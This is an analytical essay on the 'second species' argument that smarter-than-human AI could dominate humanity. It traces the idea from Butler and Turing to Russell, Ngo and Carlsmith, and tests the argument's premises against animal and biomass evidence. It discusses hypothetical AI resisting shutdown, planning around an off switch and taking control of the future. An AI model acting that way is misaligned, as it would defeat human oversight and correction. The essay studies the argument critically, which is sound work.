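# The Argument from Human Dominance to AI Dominance

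## What is the argument, and where did it come from?

The second species argument is one of the shortest arguments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could endanger humanity. Humans control the Earth as no other species does, and they owe this to their superior intelligence, since many animals are stronger, faster or more numerous. Engineers may build AI more intelligent than humans. If they do, humans would be to that AI roughly what gorillas are to humans now, and humanity's fate would depend mostly on the AI's goals.

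Intelligence here has roughly its everyday meaning, the ability to learn, reason, plan and solve problems. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told CNN in 2023 that a system is intelligent if its actions tend to achieve its objectives. By this tighter definition, even a navigation app has a little intelligence, because its directions usually get the driver to the airport. A superintelligence is an AI much more capable than any human at nearly all cognitive tasks, so a program that only plays chess does not count, however well it plays. An AI is misaligned if its goals conflict with what its developers or users intend. Russell compared building ever more capable misaligned systems to setting up a chess match between humanity and a machine. The comparison is slightly loaded, since in chess one side's gain is always the other's loss.

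Dominance and control are easy to confuse. One group dominates another when its wishes usually prevail in a conflict between them, as farmers' wishes do when farmers and gorillas want the same patch of forest. Control is the ability to steer outcomes deliberately, so the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs did not control life on Earth, despite changing it enormously.

Katja Grace, with Nathan Young and Josh Hart, broke the argument into numbered steps in AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024). AI Impacts is a research group that studies the likely course of AI, and "x-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of some other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Slightly shortened, the steps are:

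1. Humans dominate other animals, and have driven some of them extinct, primarily because humans have superior cognitive abilities.
2. So if another "species" turns up with cognitive abilities superior to those of humans, humans will lose control over the future, and most of the future's value will go with it.
3. AI will take over from humans as the "species" with the best cognitive abilities.

Under step 1, Grace and colleagues explain that humans dominate other animals in the sense that when both want to use the same land, the humans tend to get their way. Few people would dispute this, but step 2 is a much stronger claim. It goes from winning disputes over land to controlling the future, and then from losing control to losing nearly everything of value. The second inference would fail if the new species happened to want good things for humans. Grace and colleagues also list three objections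 to the argument. Elephants are much more intelligent than moths but do not obviously dominate them. A calculator is better than any human at sums but has no power over anyone. And human dominance may come less from individual minds than from culture, which lets people communicate and store what they know.

### Butler and Turing

The comparison is much older than computers. In June 1863, less than four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, Samuel Butler sent a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* to *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, under the name Cellarius. Butler was then a young English sheep farmer in New Zealand, and later became a well-known novelist. He asked what sort of creature would succeed humans in "the supremacy of the earth", and answered that humans were building it themselves. He argued that machines had developed from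 the lever to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship, faster than any animal or plant could, with human choice in place of natural selection. He expected them to gain a self-regulating power that would be to them "what intellect has been to the human race". Butler thus already assumed, without defending it, that intellect had made humans dominant.

Butler predicted that machines would domesticate humans. Humans would become to machines "what the horse and the dog are to man", and would live comfortably enough, because the machines would need people to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce. Near the end of the letter, he calls for "war to the death" against every machine, and adds that if this is impossible, humanity's servitude has already begun. It is hard to know how much of this he meant, since a footnote gives the little knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe as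 an example of a machine's rudimentary organ. Taken at face value, the letter forecasts the future by extending a trend. Its dominant machines still depend on humans and so have a reason to keep them alive, which is not true in most later versions of the argument.

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid the foundations of computer science, took up the idea in a lecture around 1951. He said that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. He referred his audience to *Erewhon*, the 1872 novel in which Butler had reworked the letter. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas in the field, Muehlhauser (2012) credits Turing with the idea that machines might take over soon after they became intelligent.

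In a BBC radio talk in May 1951, Turing remarked that pigs or rats, like machines, might in principle overtake humans, but that nobody worries about the animals because people have lived beside them for so long without seeing them grow much cleverer. Machines were different, he said, because they might overtake humans within the next thousand years. The argument later came to use animals in another way. Turing treated pigs and rats as possible rivals to show that the speed at which a rival could improve matters, whereas later versions use gorillas and chimpanzees as examples of animals that lost out to humans, as humans might lose out to machines. Turing presented all this as a real possibility, though historians still disagree about how far he was teasing his audience.

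### From the intelligence explosion to the gorilla problem

I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes with Turing during the Second World War, proposed a mechanism by which machines could overtake humans in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and argued that it would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

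Good's famous passage gives a reason to expect a wide gap between humans and machines. If each improvement helps AI make further improvements, AI need not stop slightly above the human level, and the gap could come to resemble the one between animals and humans. The passage does not mention apes, but Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, made the link to animals explicit in *Technological Singularity* (1993). He complained that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequence, which was that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool "than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins, or chimpanzees".

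Good was hopeful at first. His paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He later changed his mind, as Barrat explains in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. Barrat learned this when Good's former assistant gave him some of Good's papers. In a biographical note he wrote about himself in 1998, Good suspected that "survival" should now read "extinction", and thought that competition between countries would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

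Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, introduced the comparison with gorillas in the preface to *Superintelligence* (2014). He wrote that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves, and that the fate of humanity would depend in the same way on a machine superintelligence. He meant this as a reason to take the subject seriously. The book's detailed case for danger rests on other grounds, chiefly the claim that a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal.

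A year later Bostrom used the comparison more narrowly, to answer the common objection that someone could always switch an AI off. In a 2015 talk that AI Impacts quotes, Bostrom asked "why haven't the chimpanzees flicked the off switch to humanity, or the Neanderthals?" He pointed out that humans do have an off switch, and mimed choking. He argued that nobody has used it on the species because humans are intelligent adversaries who foresee threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligence would do this better. The reply has some force, but it overlooks the obvious difference that chimpanzees never designed humans or had any say in where the off switch went.

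AI Impacts also quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who argued that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant and only one can be. So he thought the best hope was for humans and machines to merge.

Russell gave the comparison its best-known name, the gorilla problem, in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He asks whether humans can keep their "supremacy and autonomy" in a world that contains machines much more intelligent than they are. Russell thinks the answer could be yes, if engineers stop building machines that pursue a fixed objective and instead build machines that start out uncertain about what people want. His reason for expecting trouble from the current approach relies little on the comparison with gorillas. He argues that people cannot write down everything they care about, so a powerful machine with a fixed objective will pursue something slightly wrong,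 and will resist being switched off because it cannot achieve the objective once it is off.

Russell does use apes when he answers critics. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, had argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. Russell replied in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019) that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, so by Kelly's reasoning humans are not smarter than chimpanzees. Russell called this "cold comfort" to animals that survive only because humans allow it. The reply works against Kelly because one side can hold overwhelming power without being ahead on every dimension.

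The argument leaves open which cognitive abilities matter, and Russell was perhaps too quick to dismiss this problem. He listed the observation that calculators have not taken over the world among arguments that "hardly merit refutation". Grace and colleagues more usefully take the same example to show that "cognitive abilities" is too broad, and that anyone who says superior cognitive abilities lead to dominance has to specify which ones.

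The philosopher Toby Ord brought the argument to a wide readership in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's long-term future. Ord reasoned that humanity controls its fate because of its unique mental abilities, and that if it created a more intelligent entity, it would no longer be the most intelligent thing on Earth. Without a very good plan for keeping control, it should expect to lose its place as the most powerful species as well. Ord did not regard this outcome as settled, since he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI at about one in ten over the following century.

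### Ngo, Carlsmith and the argument today

The phrase "second species" had been in circulation since *The Economist* reviewed Bostrom's book. The reviewer concluded, in a line that Russell quotes, that "introducing a second intelligent species onto Earth" had implications that deserved hard thinking. The researcher Richard Ngo made the phrase the name of an argument in *AGI safety from first principles* (Ngo, 2020), which is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks that humans can. Ngo argues that humans control the world because their intelligence lets them "coordinate complex societies and deploy advanced technology". He argues that AIs will eventually become better than humans at the kinds of task through which humans keep that control. If those AIs do not want to obey, humanity might become only the second most powerful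 "species" on Earth.

Ngo argued that intelligence leads to power indirectly, through coordination and technology. He thought the short version of the argument rested on "several vague concepts and intuitions", and replaced it with four claims: people will build AIs much more intelligent than humans; those AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals; those goals will be misaligned with human ones; and the AIs will gain control of humanity's future as a result. He said only that there was a significant chance of all this happening without a concerted effort to prevent it.

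At the end of the report, Ngo ranked the four claims by confidence, taking each as conditional on the ones before it. He was surest that people will build much more intelligent AIs, and next surest that such AIs would gain control if they were autonomous and misaligned. He was less sure that they would be misaligned, and least sure that they would be agents with large-scale goals. The comparison with other species gives the least support to this last claim. Humans had what he calls a "relentless drive to survive and thrive", and he thought their intelligence would have been no use without it, but the comparison doesn't show whether an AI would have a similar drive.

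Ngo acknowledged "big question marks" over key premises but still thought the argument deserved serious work. He explained why with an analogy borrowed from Russell. If a message from space announced that aliens would land within the next century, it would make sense to prepare even if people doubted that the message was real or that the aliens were hostile. But Ngo warned against applying this reasoning to tiny probabilities. If the chance of catastrophe were far below one percent, he wrote, some basic confusion in the concepts would probably need clearing up first.

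In *Gentleness and the artificial Other* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reduced the argument to one premise, that AGIs would be like a second advanced species on Earth and more powerful than humans, and one conclusion: "That's scary." He called this "very far from airtight logic" but liked it as an intuition pump, a scenario that makes a conclusion feel natural without proving it. When he has only two sentences to explain AI risk, he often says that chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans. With a little more time, he adds that people would be unable to stop superintelligent AIs whose goals conflicted with human interests. For a more rigorous case, he refers readers to a longer argument of his own about AIs that seek power. He spends most of the essay complaining about how much the story of conflict between species leaves out, such as curiosity about a new kind of mind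 and the possibility that some AIs will deserve moral concern.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California, were less cautious in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), whose title is a flat prediction. Their first chapter presents intelligence as humanity's special power, but the comparison with animals is only their starting point. The prediction also depends heavily on the claim that current training methods give AIs goals nobody intended. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, has helped to popularise a closely related argument by remarking that less intelligent things very rarely control more intelligent ones.

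*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), first released in December 2025 and revised in September 2026, provides some evidence of how often people in public debate reason this way. The study used a set of language models to extract guests' reasoning from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman interview podcast released between April 2018 and March 2026. The models found 1,943 conclusions about AI, of which 209 concerned existential risk. Of those, 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. The models then grouped lines of reasoning that relied on the same causal story.

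The group closest to the second species argument is "Intelligence gap makes AI uncontrollable". The reasoning is that AI will surpass human intelligence, that a far more intelligent entity can predict and exploit less intelligent beings, and that humans will therefore be unable to control AI or bargain with it. Koçak and colleagues counted six such chains of reasoning, from four speakers. In another seven, from six speakers, AI makes humans obsolete and succeeds them as the dominant species, which is close to Butler's forecast. The largest pessimistic group, with 14 chains from 12 speakers, starts from misaligned goals. On the optimistic side, five speakers replied that the human urge to dominate comes from natural selection, not intelligence, so a designed machine would lack it.

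These numbers are small and come from one programme whose host picks the guests, and they measure how common an argument is rather than how good it is. Still, they suggest that people who argue about AI risk at length use the bare comparison of intelligence less often than its place in short introductions might lead one to expect. Koçak and colleagues also found that for 76% of the conclusions in the whole collection, the speaker had relied on at least one premise without stating it.

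## What must be true for the conclusion to follow?

The three steps that AI Impacts listed leave a good deal unstated. They go from an explanation of one species' success to a forecast about a newcomer, with no mention of what the newcomer would want or of the fact that humans would have built it. With those gaps filled in, the argument looks like this:

1. Humans dominate the other species on Earth.
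2. They do so because they are much more intelligent than those species.
3. Human dominance is an instance of a general rule: if one group is much more intelligent than another, has aims that conflict with the other's, and faces no special restraint, it will come to dominate the other. The rule holds for minds of every kind, including minds above the human level.
4. AI will become much more intelligent than humans, in the sense of "intelligent" that appears in the rule.
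5. AI will be a contender, with aims of its own that conflict with human aims.
6. Nothing about the way AI comes into the world will put it under a special restraint.
7. Therefore, AI will come to dominate humans.

This version is valid, meaning that if all the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. Premises 3 to 6 entail the conclusion on their own. The first two, which state facts about humans and animals, matter only as evidence for the general rule, and someone could agree with everything Russell wrote about gorillas and still reject that rule.

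Doubts about the premises also add up. If each of premises 3 to 6 had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four were true would be 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The conclusion would be at least this likely, since AI might come to dominate humans in some way that the argument does not cover. The conclusion covers only dominance, not the loss of most of the future's value.

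Few people would deny that humans dominate other species, although *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) points out that human control over them has limits. The explanation in premise 2 is more doubtful, because accumulated culture may account for human dominance better than individual intelligence does. But the conclusion depends most on the general rule, which people often assume without noticing. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) outlines the usual case for AI risk before criticizing it. One step in that case applies the general rule to AI, claiming that AI would find power and resources easier to get than humans would because it would be far more intelligent.

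Carlsmith offered a counterexample to any simple version of the rule. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, but they have never controlled the fate of mice. A defender can reply that chimpanzees and mice seldom want the same things, or that the difference in intelligence was too small. *A response to Richards et al*, a reply to some critics of AI risk, makes the second point about humans and rhinos. It argues that if humans were only 5%, 100% or even 500% more intelligent than rhinos, they probably could not push them towards extinction. Nobody has a scale that gives those percentages a meaning, but they illustrate the idea that intelligence brings dominance only past some threshold. On this view, the argument needs AI to pass a threshold relative to humans too.

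Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, doubted that there is another threshold to pass. He argued that humans pulled away from chimpanzees by acquiring symbolic language and technology that improves from one generation to the next. In his view, each was a step from nothing to something, which a species can take only once, so AI could improve on human science and machinery but could not repeat the original step of acquiring them.

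Vinding used chess to argue that humans may be closer to the limit of ability than people imagine. On the Elo scale, which predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings, a novice has about 800 points, the highest human rating ever is 2882, and estimates for a perfect machine are around 3600. The best human is therefore much closer to perfect play than to a novice. But by Vinding's figures, a player 700 points behind wins only about 1.5% of the time, so a fairly small gap at the top can still decide almost every game. Chess is also a closed game with fixed rules, and nobody knows where the limit is for science or strategy.

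The comparison with animals gives little support to the last two premises. Grace treats goal-directedness as a separate premise, and the reasons she lists for it are about AI, for example that goal-directed behaviour is economically valuable and that training might produce it unintentionally. On restraint, Carlsmith noted that chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution of humans, whereas humans will steer much of how AI develops. He thought this was a more important weakness in the comparison than the point about mice.

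### Three meanings of "intelligence"

The word "intelligent" appears in premises 2, 3 and 4, and the deduction is valid only if the word means the same thing each time. It could mean the ability to do well on tests. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) gives AI the kinds of tests that psychologists give people, and combines the results into a score on which 100% means matching or exceeding a well-educated adult. With this meaning, anyone can check premise 4. But premise 2 becomes strange, because gorillas have never taken these tests, and doing badly on them is not a plausible explanation for how gorillas lost their forests. The general rule would also need evidence that groups with better scores tend to dominate.

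Another meaning is the ability to achieve goals. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, went through more than a dozen definitions from psychology and concluded that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They regarded it as the effect of capacities such as reasoning and planning, so a machine could be intelligent through capacities that humans lack. They then turned their definition into a formula:

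$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here π is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far. An environment, μ, is anything the agent can interact with, such as a game or a maze. It responds to each action with an observation and a numerical reward. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which Legg and Hutter cap at 1. E is the set of all such environments that a computer could simulate. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each environment has a weight of 2^(−K(μ)), so every extra bit halves its weight. The agent's universal intelligence, Υ (upsilon), is the weighted sum of its expected rewards across the environments in E.

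Suppose there were only two environments, a simple game with a complexity of 3 bits and a complicated one with a complexity of 10 bits. Their weights would be 1/8 and 1/1,024. A specialist that earned the full reward in the complicated game and nothing in the simple one would score about 0.001. A generalist that earned half the reward in each would score about 0.063, over sixty times as much. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter gave a very low score to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997.

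Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter did not know how well a human would score. They wondered whether people would do much better than some learning algorithms, because so much of the brain is specialised for human senses.

This definition brings intelligence closer to power, because an agent that achieves its goals in almost every environment seems likely to achieve them when humans oppose it. But a high total score guarantees little about how an agent would do in any particular environment. A struggle with humanity for control of the Earth would be one extremely complex environment, so its weight in the sum would be minute. Two agents could have almost the same score even if only one of them would win that struggle.

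Legg and Hutter also distinguished intelligence from success. In one of their examples, a man lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "yes or no?" about each. He hands over the note if the answer is yes and keeps it if no. By the thirteenth note, the intelligent answer is obviously yes, but the man has secretly decided to shoot anyone who gives it, so a fool who says no survives.

In *Human ≠ AGI*, Yampolskiy (2020) used Legg's definition to argue that a single system combining the AI abilities of 2020 would outperform any individual person on average across all possible problems. Nobody had built this system, but it seems unlikely that combining translation software with game-playing programs would have given it power over anyone. If Yampolskiy was right about the average, then outperforming people on average is not enough for dominance.

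Some people go further and use "intelligence" to mean whatever enables an agent to get its way. The general rule is then true by definition, and no fact about chimpanzees and mice could count against it. But premise 4 now means that AI will have whatever it takes to get its way with humans, which is almost the conclusion. We would have to look at AI to find out whether this is true, because the history of humans and gorillas can't settle it.

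The example of a calculator shows how much the argument depends on what "intelligence" means. If intelligence is a score on an arithmetic test, the calculator beats every human and the general rule looks false. By Legg and Hutter's definition, the calculator has almost no intelligence, since it pursues no goals and is useless outside arithmetic. If intelligence is whatever produces power, the calculator has none. Russell was right that calculators are no reason to relax about superhuman AI, but only because he had a broader meaning in mind. An argument that used "intelligence" to mean test scores in premise 4 and whatever produces power in premise 3 would seem plausible only because the meaning changed.

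In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), Häggström reports that Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon claimed the standard argument for AI risk involves a similar switch. In their view, the prediction of superintelligent AI relies on "general" intelligence, while the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goals relies on "instrumental" intelligence, meaning skill at finding means to a given end. Häggström replied that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. If so, the argument can use one meaning throughout, but its defenders still have to show that AI will have enough instrumental intelligence to overcome human opposition.

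Carlsmith's solution was to define intelligence more modestly. By "more intelligent" he meant better at things like planning, learning, communicating and remembering, and he expressly left out "achieving objectives". His main argument hardly uses the word and is instead about whether AI will outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. This is probably the most useful form of premise 4, because people can test AI on such tasks and a calculator plainly fails at them. Still, skill at those tasks might not be enough for dominance.

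### Is intelligence one scale?

Kevin Kelly objected that the question of who is more intelligent has no answer, and Russell responded with the example of the chimpanzee's memory. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017) complained that people think of intelligence as being like loudness, a single quantity that can keep increasing. If it were, he wrote, scientists should be able to rank parrots, octopuses, squirrels and gorillas from least to most intelligent, but they have no evidence for such a ranking. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which is far beyond any human. Kelly also expected trade-offs to prevent any one mind from excelling at everything. After two centuries of industry, machines together can beat a person at any physical feat, but no single machine can beat an average person at all of them.

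Besides pointing to chimpanzees, Russell replied that a machine might surpass humans on every relevant dimension and so be smarter even by Kelly's strict standard. Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* illustrates this with baseball. Playing centre field takes several skills, including running, throwing and hitting, but every major-league centre fielder is better than the post's author at each of them, and so vastly better at the position. Carlsmith similarly noted that houses differ in many ways, but a mansion can still be better to live in than a shack. Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues (2017) responded with a parody dated 1 April, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, which promises at least seven arguments that machines can never be larger than humans.

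A reader of the Princeton post objected that everyone knows which skills make a good centre fielder, but nobody has such a list for intelligence. This seems right, and it limits Russell's replies. Unless one side is ahead on every dimension, there is no overall ranking until someone decides how much each ability counts. For this argument, the abilities that count are the ones that settle conflicts. The chimpanzee example shows that short-term memory was not decisive, but it doesn't show what was.

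Among AI systems, at least, scores on different tests rise and fall together. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a leaderboard from July 2026 on which 96 configurations had scores on all twelve main benchmarks. Each configuration was a model at a particular effort setting. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79. In a three-factor summary of the scores, the first factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance the benchmarks shared. Yet several factors predicted a model's score on a held-out benchmark slightly better than a single index did, at least with the linear methods that fitted best.

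A general factor need not mean that AI has one general ability. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* explains that such a factor would also appear if developers worked separately on many unrelated skills because customers wanted all of them. The post cites a smaller second pattern in the data as a hint of this, in which Anthropic's Claude models did well at carrying out long tasks but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. If this explanation is right, AI might get better at everything developers pay to improve and still lag at something that matters in a conflict.

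A single scale works much less well when it includes humans as well as AI models. Most humans score almost perfectly on certain abstract puzzles and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many AI models do the opposite. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab therefore used four scales in *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026). At the end of August 2026, the best models were ahead of every group of humans in scientific knowledge and reasoning, roughly level with skilled generalists on long practical tasks, and behind human experts on abstract puzzles. Kelly would have expected this mixed profile. The placings are uncertain, though, because the researchers had scores for only 6% of the possible pairs of test and test-taker, and four of their ten runs placed the human groups differently.

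Kelly (2026), in *Three Modes of Cognition*, wrote that AI already had far more book knowledge than humans, but that it lacked a reliable sense of the physical world and did not keep learning from its mistakes. This is a better objection than his earlier claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, because it is specific about the abilities AI would still need. However, further progress in AI could remove it.

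### From individuals to species

The word "species" allows a similar change of meaning. Intelligence, as people usually measure it, is a property of individuals, but many farmers, loggers and miners took over the gorillas' forests, with the help of tools, markets and governments. Carlsmith acknowledged in a footnote that the most powerful human actors are groups equipped with technology, such as countries and companies. So premise 2 explains a fact about a group by a property of its members.

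Premise 4 has the same problem, because the evidence for it mostly compares one AI model with one person. Such comparisons don't show that AI systems together would outdo humanity. Yampolskiy thought his combined system of 2020 would outperform any person, but "perhaps not humanity as a whole seen as a single agent". Carlsmith answered that AI agents could also form groups and use technology, and might do both better than humans. They might, but then the premise is about how well AIs would work together and what resources they would have, and a single model's high score is only indirect evidence of that.

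It is also unclear who would belong to the AI "species". The people who displaced gorillas were mostly pursuing their own goals and often competing with one another, so AIs could likewise dominate humans without acting as a single agent. But those people wanted the land for themselves or for other humans, and none of them were working for gorillas. If AIs worked faithfully for rival companies and governments, the strongest AI might win every contest and still leave some group of humans in charge. Under Premise 5, AI has aims that conflict with human ones, which rules this out, so calling AI a species makes that premise seem more obvious than it is.

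### One case or many?

People rarely offer the second species argument as a strict deduction, since nobody can prove the general rule and a single counterexample would refute it. A weaker form generalises from past cases. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) notes that the survival of tigers, gorillas and many other powerful animals now depends on humans, and quotes Hinton's remark that less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones. A generalisation can survive a few exceptions, but it needs a reasonable number of independent cases.

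Humans dominate thousands of species, but as evidence about what causes dominance, these are close to a single case, because the dominant species is always the same. If a chess champion beats a thousand opponents, the results are excellent evidence that the champion is good at chess but very poor evidence about why. The champion may also be left-handed and rich, and all thousand results fit each of these explanations equally well. Humans differ from other animals in their intelligence, but also in their language, their hands, their cooperation with strangers and their habit of building on what earlier generations knew. Richards and colleagues, whom *A response to Richards et al* addresses, accepted that humans had driven less intelligent species extinct, but knew of no nonhuman species that had driven a less intelligent one extinct.

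An analogy needs only one case, but it requires that AI stand to humans as humans stand to gorillas in every respect that matters. Other analogies are also available. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* accepts that AI and humans may turn out like the owl and the sparrows in Bostrom's fable, in which sparrows plan to raise an owl as their servant. But it also considers mutualism, in which two species each provide something the other needs, and concludes that what matters is how likely each relationship is. An analogy can show that AI dominance is worth worrying about, but not how likely it is.

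A more promising approach, inference to the best explanation, is to find the hypothesis that best explains human dominance and then see what it predicts about AI. This too can start from one case, but it requires considering rival hypotheses and having evidence that favours one over the others. Human dominance alone is not such evidence, as a small calculation shows.

Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.5 to the hypothesis that higher intelligence suffices for dominance, 0.3 to the hypothesis that cumulative culture suffices, and 0.2 to neither. Suppose human dominance had a probability of 0.9 under each of the first two hypotheses and 0.1 if neither is true. To apply Bayes' theorem, we multiply each starting probability by the probability of human dominance under that hypothesis. This gives 0.45, 0.27 and 0.02, and dividing by their sum, 0.74, gives new probabilities of about 0.61,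 0.36 and 0.03.

The intelligence hypothesis has risen from 0.5 to 0.61, which may be why human dominance feels like evidence for it. But the culture hypothesis has risen in the same proportion, at the expense of "neither". The odds between the two are exactly where they started:

$$\frac{0.5}{0.3} \times \frac{0.9}{0.9} = \frac{5}{3}$$

The calculation treats the hypotheses as mutually exclusive, but intelligence and culture may both be necessary. The 0.9s are also assumptions. A defender could argue that human dominance was more likely if intelligence suffices than if culture does, but would need a reason beyond the fact that humans dominate.

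An observation that was three times as probable on the culture hypothesis as on the intelligence hypothesis would shift the odds from 5:3 in favour of intelligence to 9:5 in favour of culture. Researchers could look for one in cases where intelligence and accumulated culture don't occur together, such as clever animals with little culture, or people with modern brains who lived before much culture had built up.

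## Does dominance follow intelligence among other animals?

Chimpanzees, elephants and crows can solve problems that most other species cannot, yet they have little culture and no books, markets or steel. If dominance follows intelligence, these animals should tend to get their way when their aims conflict with those of less intelligent ones. Nobody disputes that humans are dominant, but their dominance is patchier than the argument usually assumes, so it helps to examine it first.

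### How far human dominance reaches

The easiest thing to measure is weight. Biologists call the combined weight of all the living members of a group its biomass, and often count only the carbon, so that water doesn't distort the comparison. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018), in *The biomass distribution on Earth*, drew on hundreds of studies to estimate it for every major group of living things. Some of their estimates, in billions of tonnes of carbon, are:

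| Group | Biomass | Compared with humans |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | 450 | 7,500 times |
| Bacteria | 70 | about 1,200 times |
| Fish | 0.7 | about 12 times |
| Livestock | 0.1 | nearly twice |
| Humans | 0.06 | – |
| Antarctic krill (one species) | 0.05 | slightly less |
| Termites | 0.05 | slightly less |
| Wild mammals | 0.007 | about a ninth |

Humans make up roughly one ten-thousandth of the biomass on Earth, about the same as termites. The figure for bacteria could be wrong by a factor of ten, but they would still far outweigh people. Humans dominate by biomass only when compared with animals fairly similar to them. People and their livestock together weigh over twenty times as much as all wild mammals, and domestic poultry weigh more than twice as much as all wild birds.

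This imbalance is recent. In *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025), Lior Greenspoon and colleagues estimated that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly the same as humans and their domesticated mammals. Humans and their domesticated mammals now weigh about 1.1 billion tonnes. Wild mammals weigh about 60 million, according to the Weizmann Institute, where Greenspoon did the research. The ratio therefore rose from about 1:1 to 18:1 in under two centuries. Human brains can hardly have changed in that time, so something other than individual intelligence must explain most of the shift.

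Weight is only a rough proxy for dominance. Livestock make up 59% of the world's mammals by weight and humans 36%, according to the statistics site Our World in Data, yet humans control the livestock. Land use, which AI Impacts made the test of whose wishes prevail, is more direct evidence. Livestock production takes up over a quarter of the world's land surface, according to *Livestock–wildlife interactions*, and *Circling the drain*, an article about the extinction crisis, reports that 70% of the land where plants could grow has changed from its natural state.

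Humans also move more than all wild land animals combined, when movement is measured as a group's weight multiplied by the distance it travels in a year. In *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined*, Rosenberg, Wiedenhofer and colleagues (2025) found that human movement was about forty times that of all wild land mammals, birds and arthropods together, even though those animals outweigh humans about ten to one. Human walking alone was about six times the animals' total.

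The number of species that humans have driven extinct is harder to interpret. *Circling the drain* reports that slightly fewer than 700 vertebrate species have gone extinct, or extinct in the wild, over the past 520 years, but many other losses must have gone unrecorded, especially among small invertebrates. Counting species can also hide a collapse in the number of animals. Greenspoon and colleagues found that wild marine mammals had lost about 70% of their biomass since the 1850s, although only about 2% of their species had died out.

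Estimates for earlier periods are much less certain. Bar-On and colleagues put the biomass of wild land mammals at about seven times today's level before the prehistoric extinctions of large animals, to which humans contributed. They warned that such figures are very hard to estimate, and *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* says that many people who quote them ignore the warning.

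### Mosquitoes, emus and a cat

Human dominance looks much weaker against small organisms. Malaria killed about 634,000 people in 2025, some 6,000 more than the year before, as Santhosh (2026) reported in *Malaria deaths climb in 2025 as funding pressure looms, WHO says*. The parasite that causes malaria is a single cell with no brain, and the mosquitoes that spread it have tiny brains. Between 2015 and 2025, annual cases rose from 59 to 64.2 per 1,000 people at risk.

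Humans have eliminated malaria in some places but not in others. The World Health Organization has certified 47 countries and one territory as free of it, including Georgia and Suriname in 2025, while Ethiopia and Nigeria had the largest increases in cases that year. These outcomes differ because of climate, the local mosquitoes and the money for treatment and prevention, not because of any difference in the parasite's intelligence. A defender of the argument could fairly reply that a parasite has no wishes that could prevail over anyone's. But people want the parasite gone, and many countries still have malaria even though people have known for more than a century how it spreads.

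Rats do well in cities even though city governments pay people to kill them. Our World in Data notes that rodents and bats make up over 90% of mammals by number. Ships have carried rats to islands around the world, where they eat the eggs and chicks of native birds. Rats are a familiar example of an invasive species, one that people move to a new region, often by accident, and then struggle to remove.

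Accidents of this kind show that humans have far more effect on the Earth than control over it. Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that the movement of animals in the ocean has fallen by about 60% since 1850, mainly because of fishing and whaling. The people who fished and whaled wanted food and oil, and did not intend this decline. Climate warming is another enormous effect that nobody intended. So an AI that affected the world as much as humans do now would not necessarily control it.

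In *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk on his website Idle Words, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski used two comic examples to question how much intelligence can achieve. One was Australia's "Emu War" of 1932, in which soldiers with machine guns tried to cull the emus that were damaging farmers' wheat. The birds scattered, and the soldiers withdrew without solving the problem. Cegłowski said the emus had used guerrilla tactics and won.

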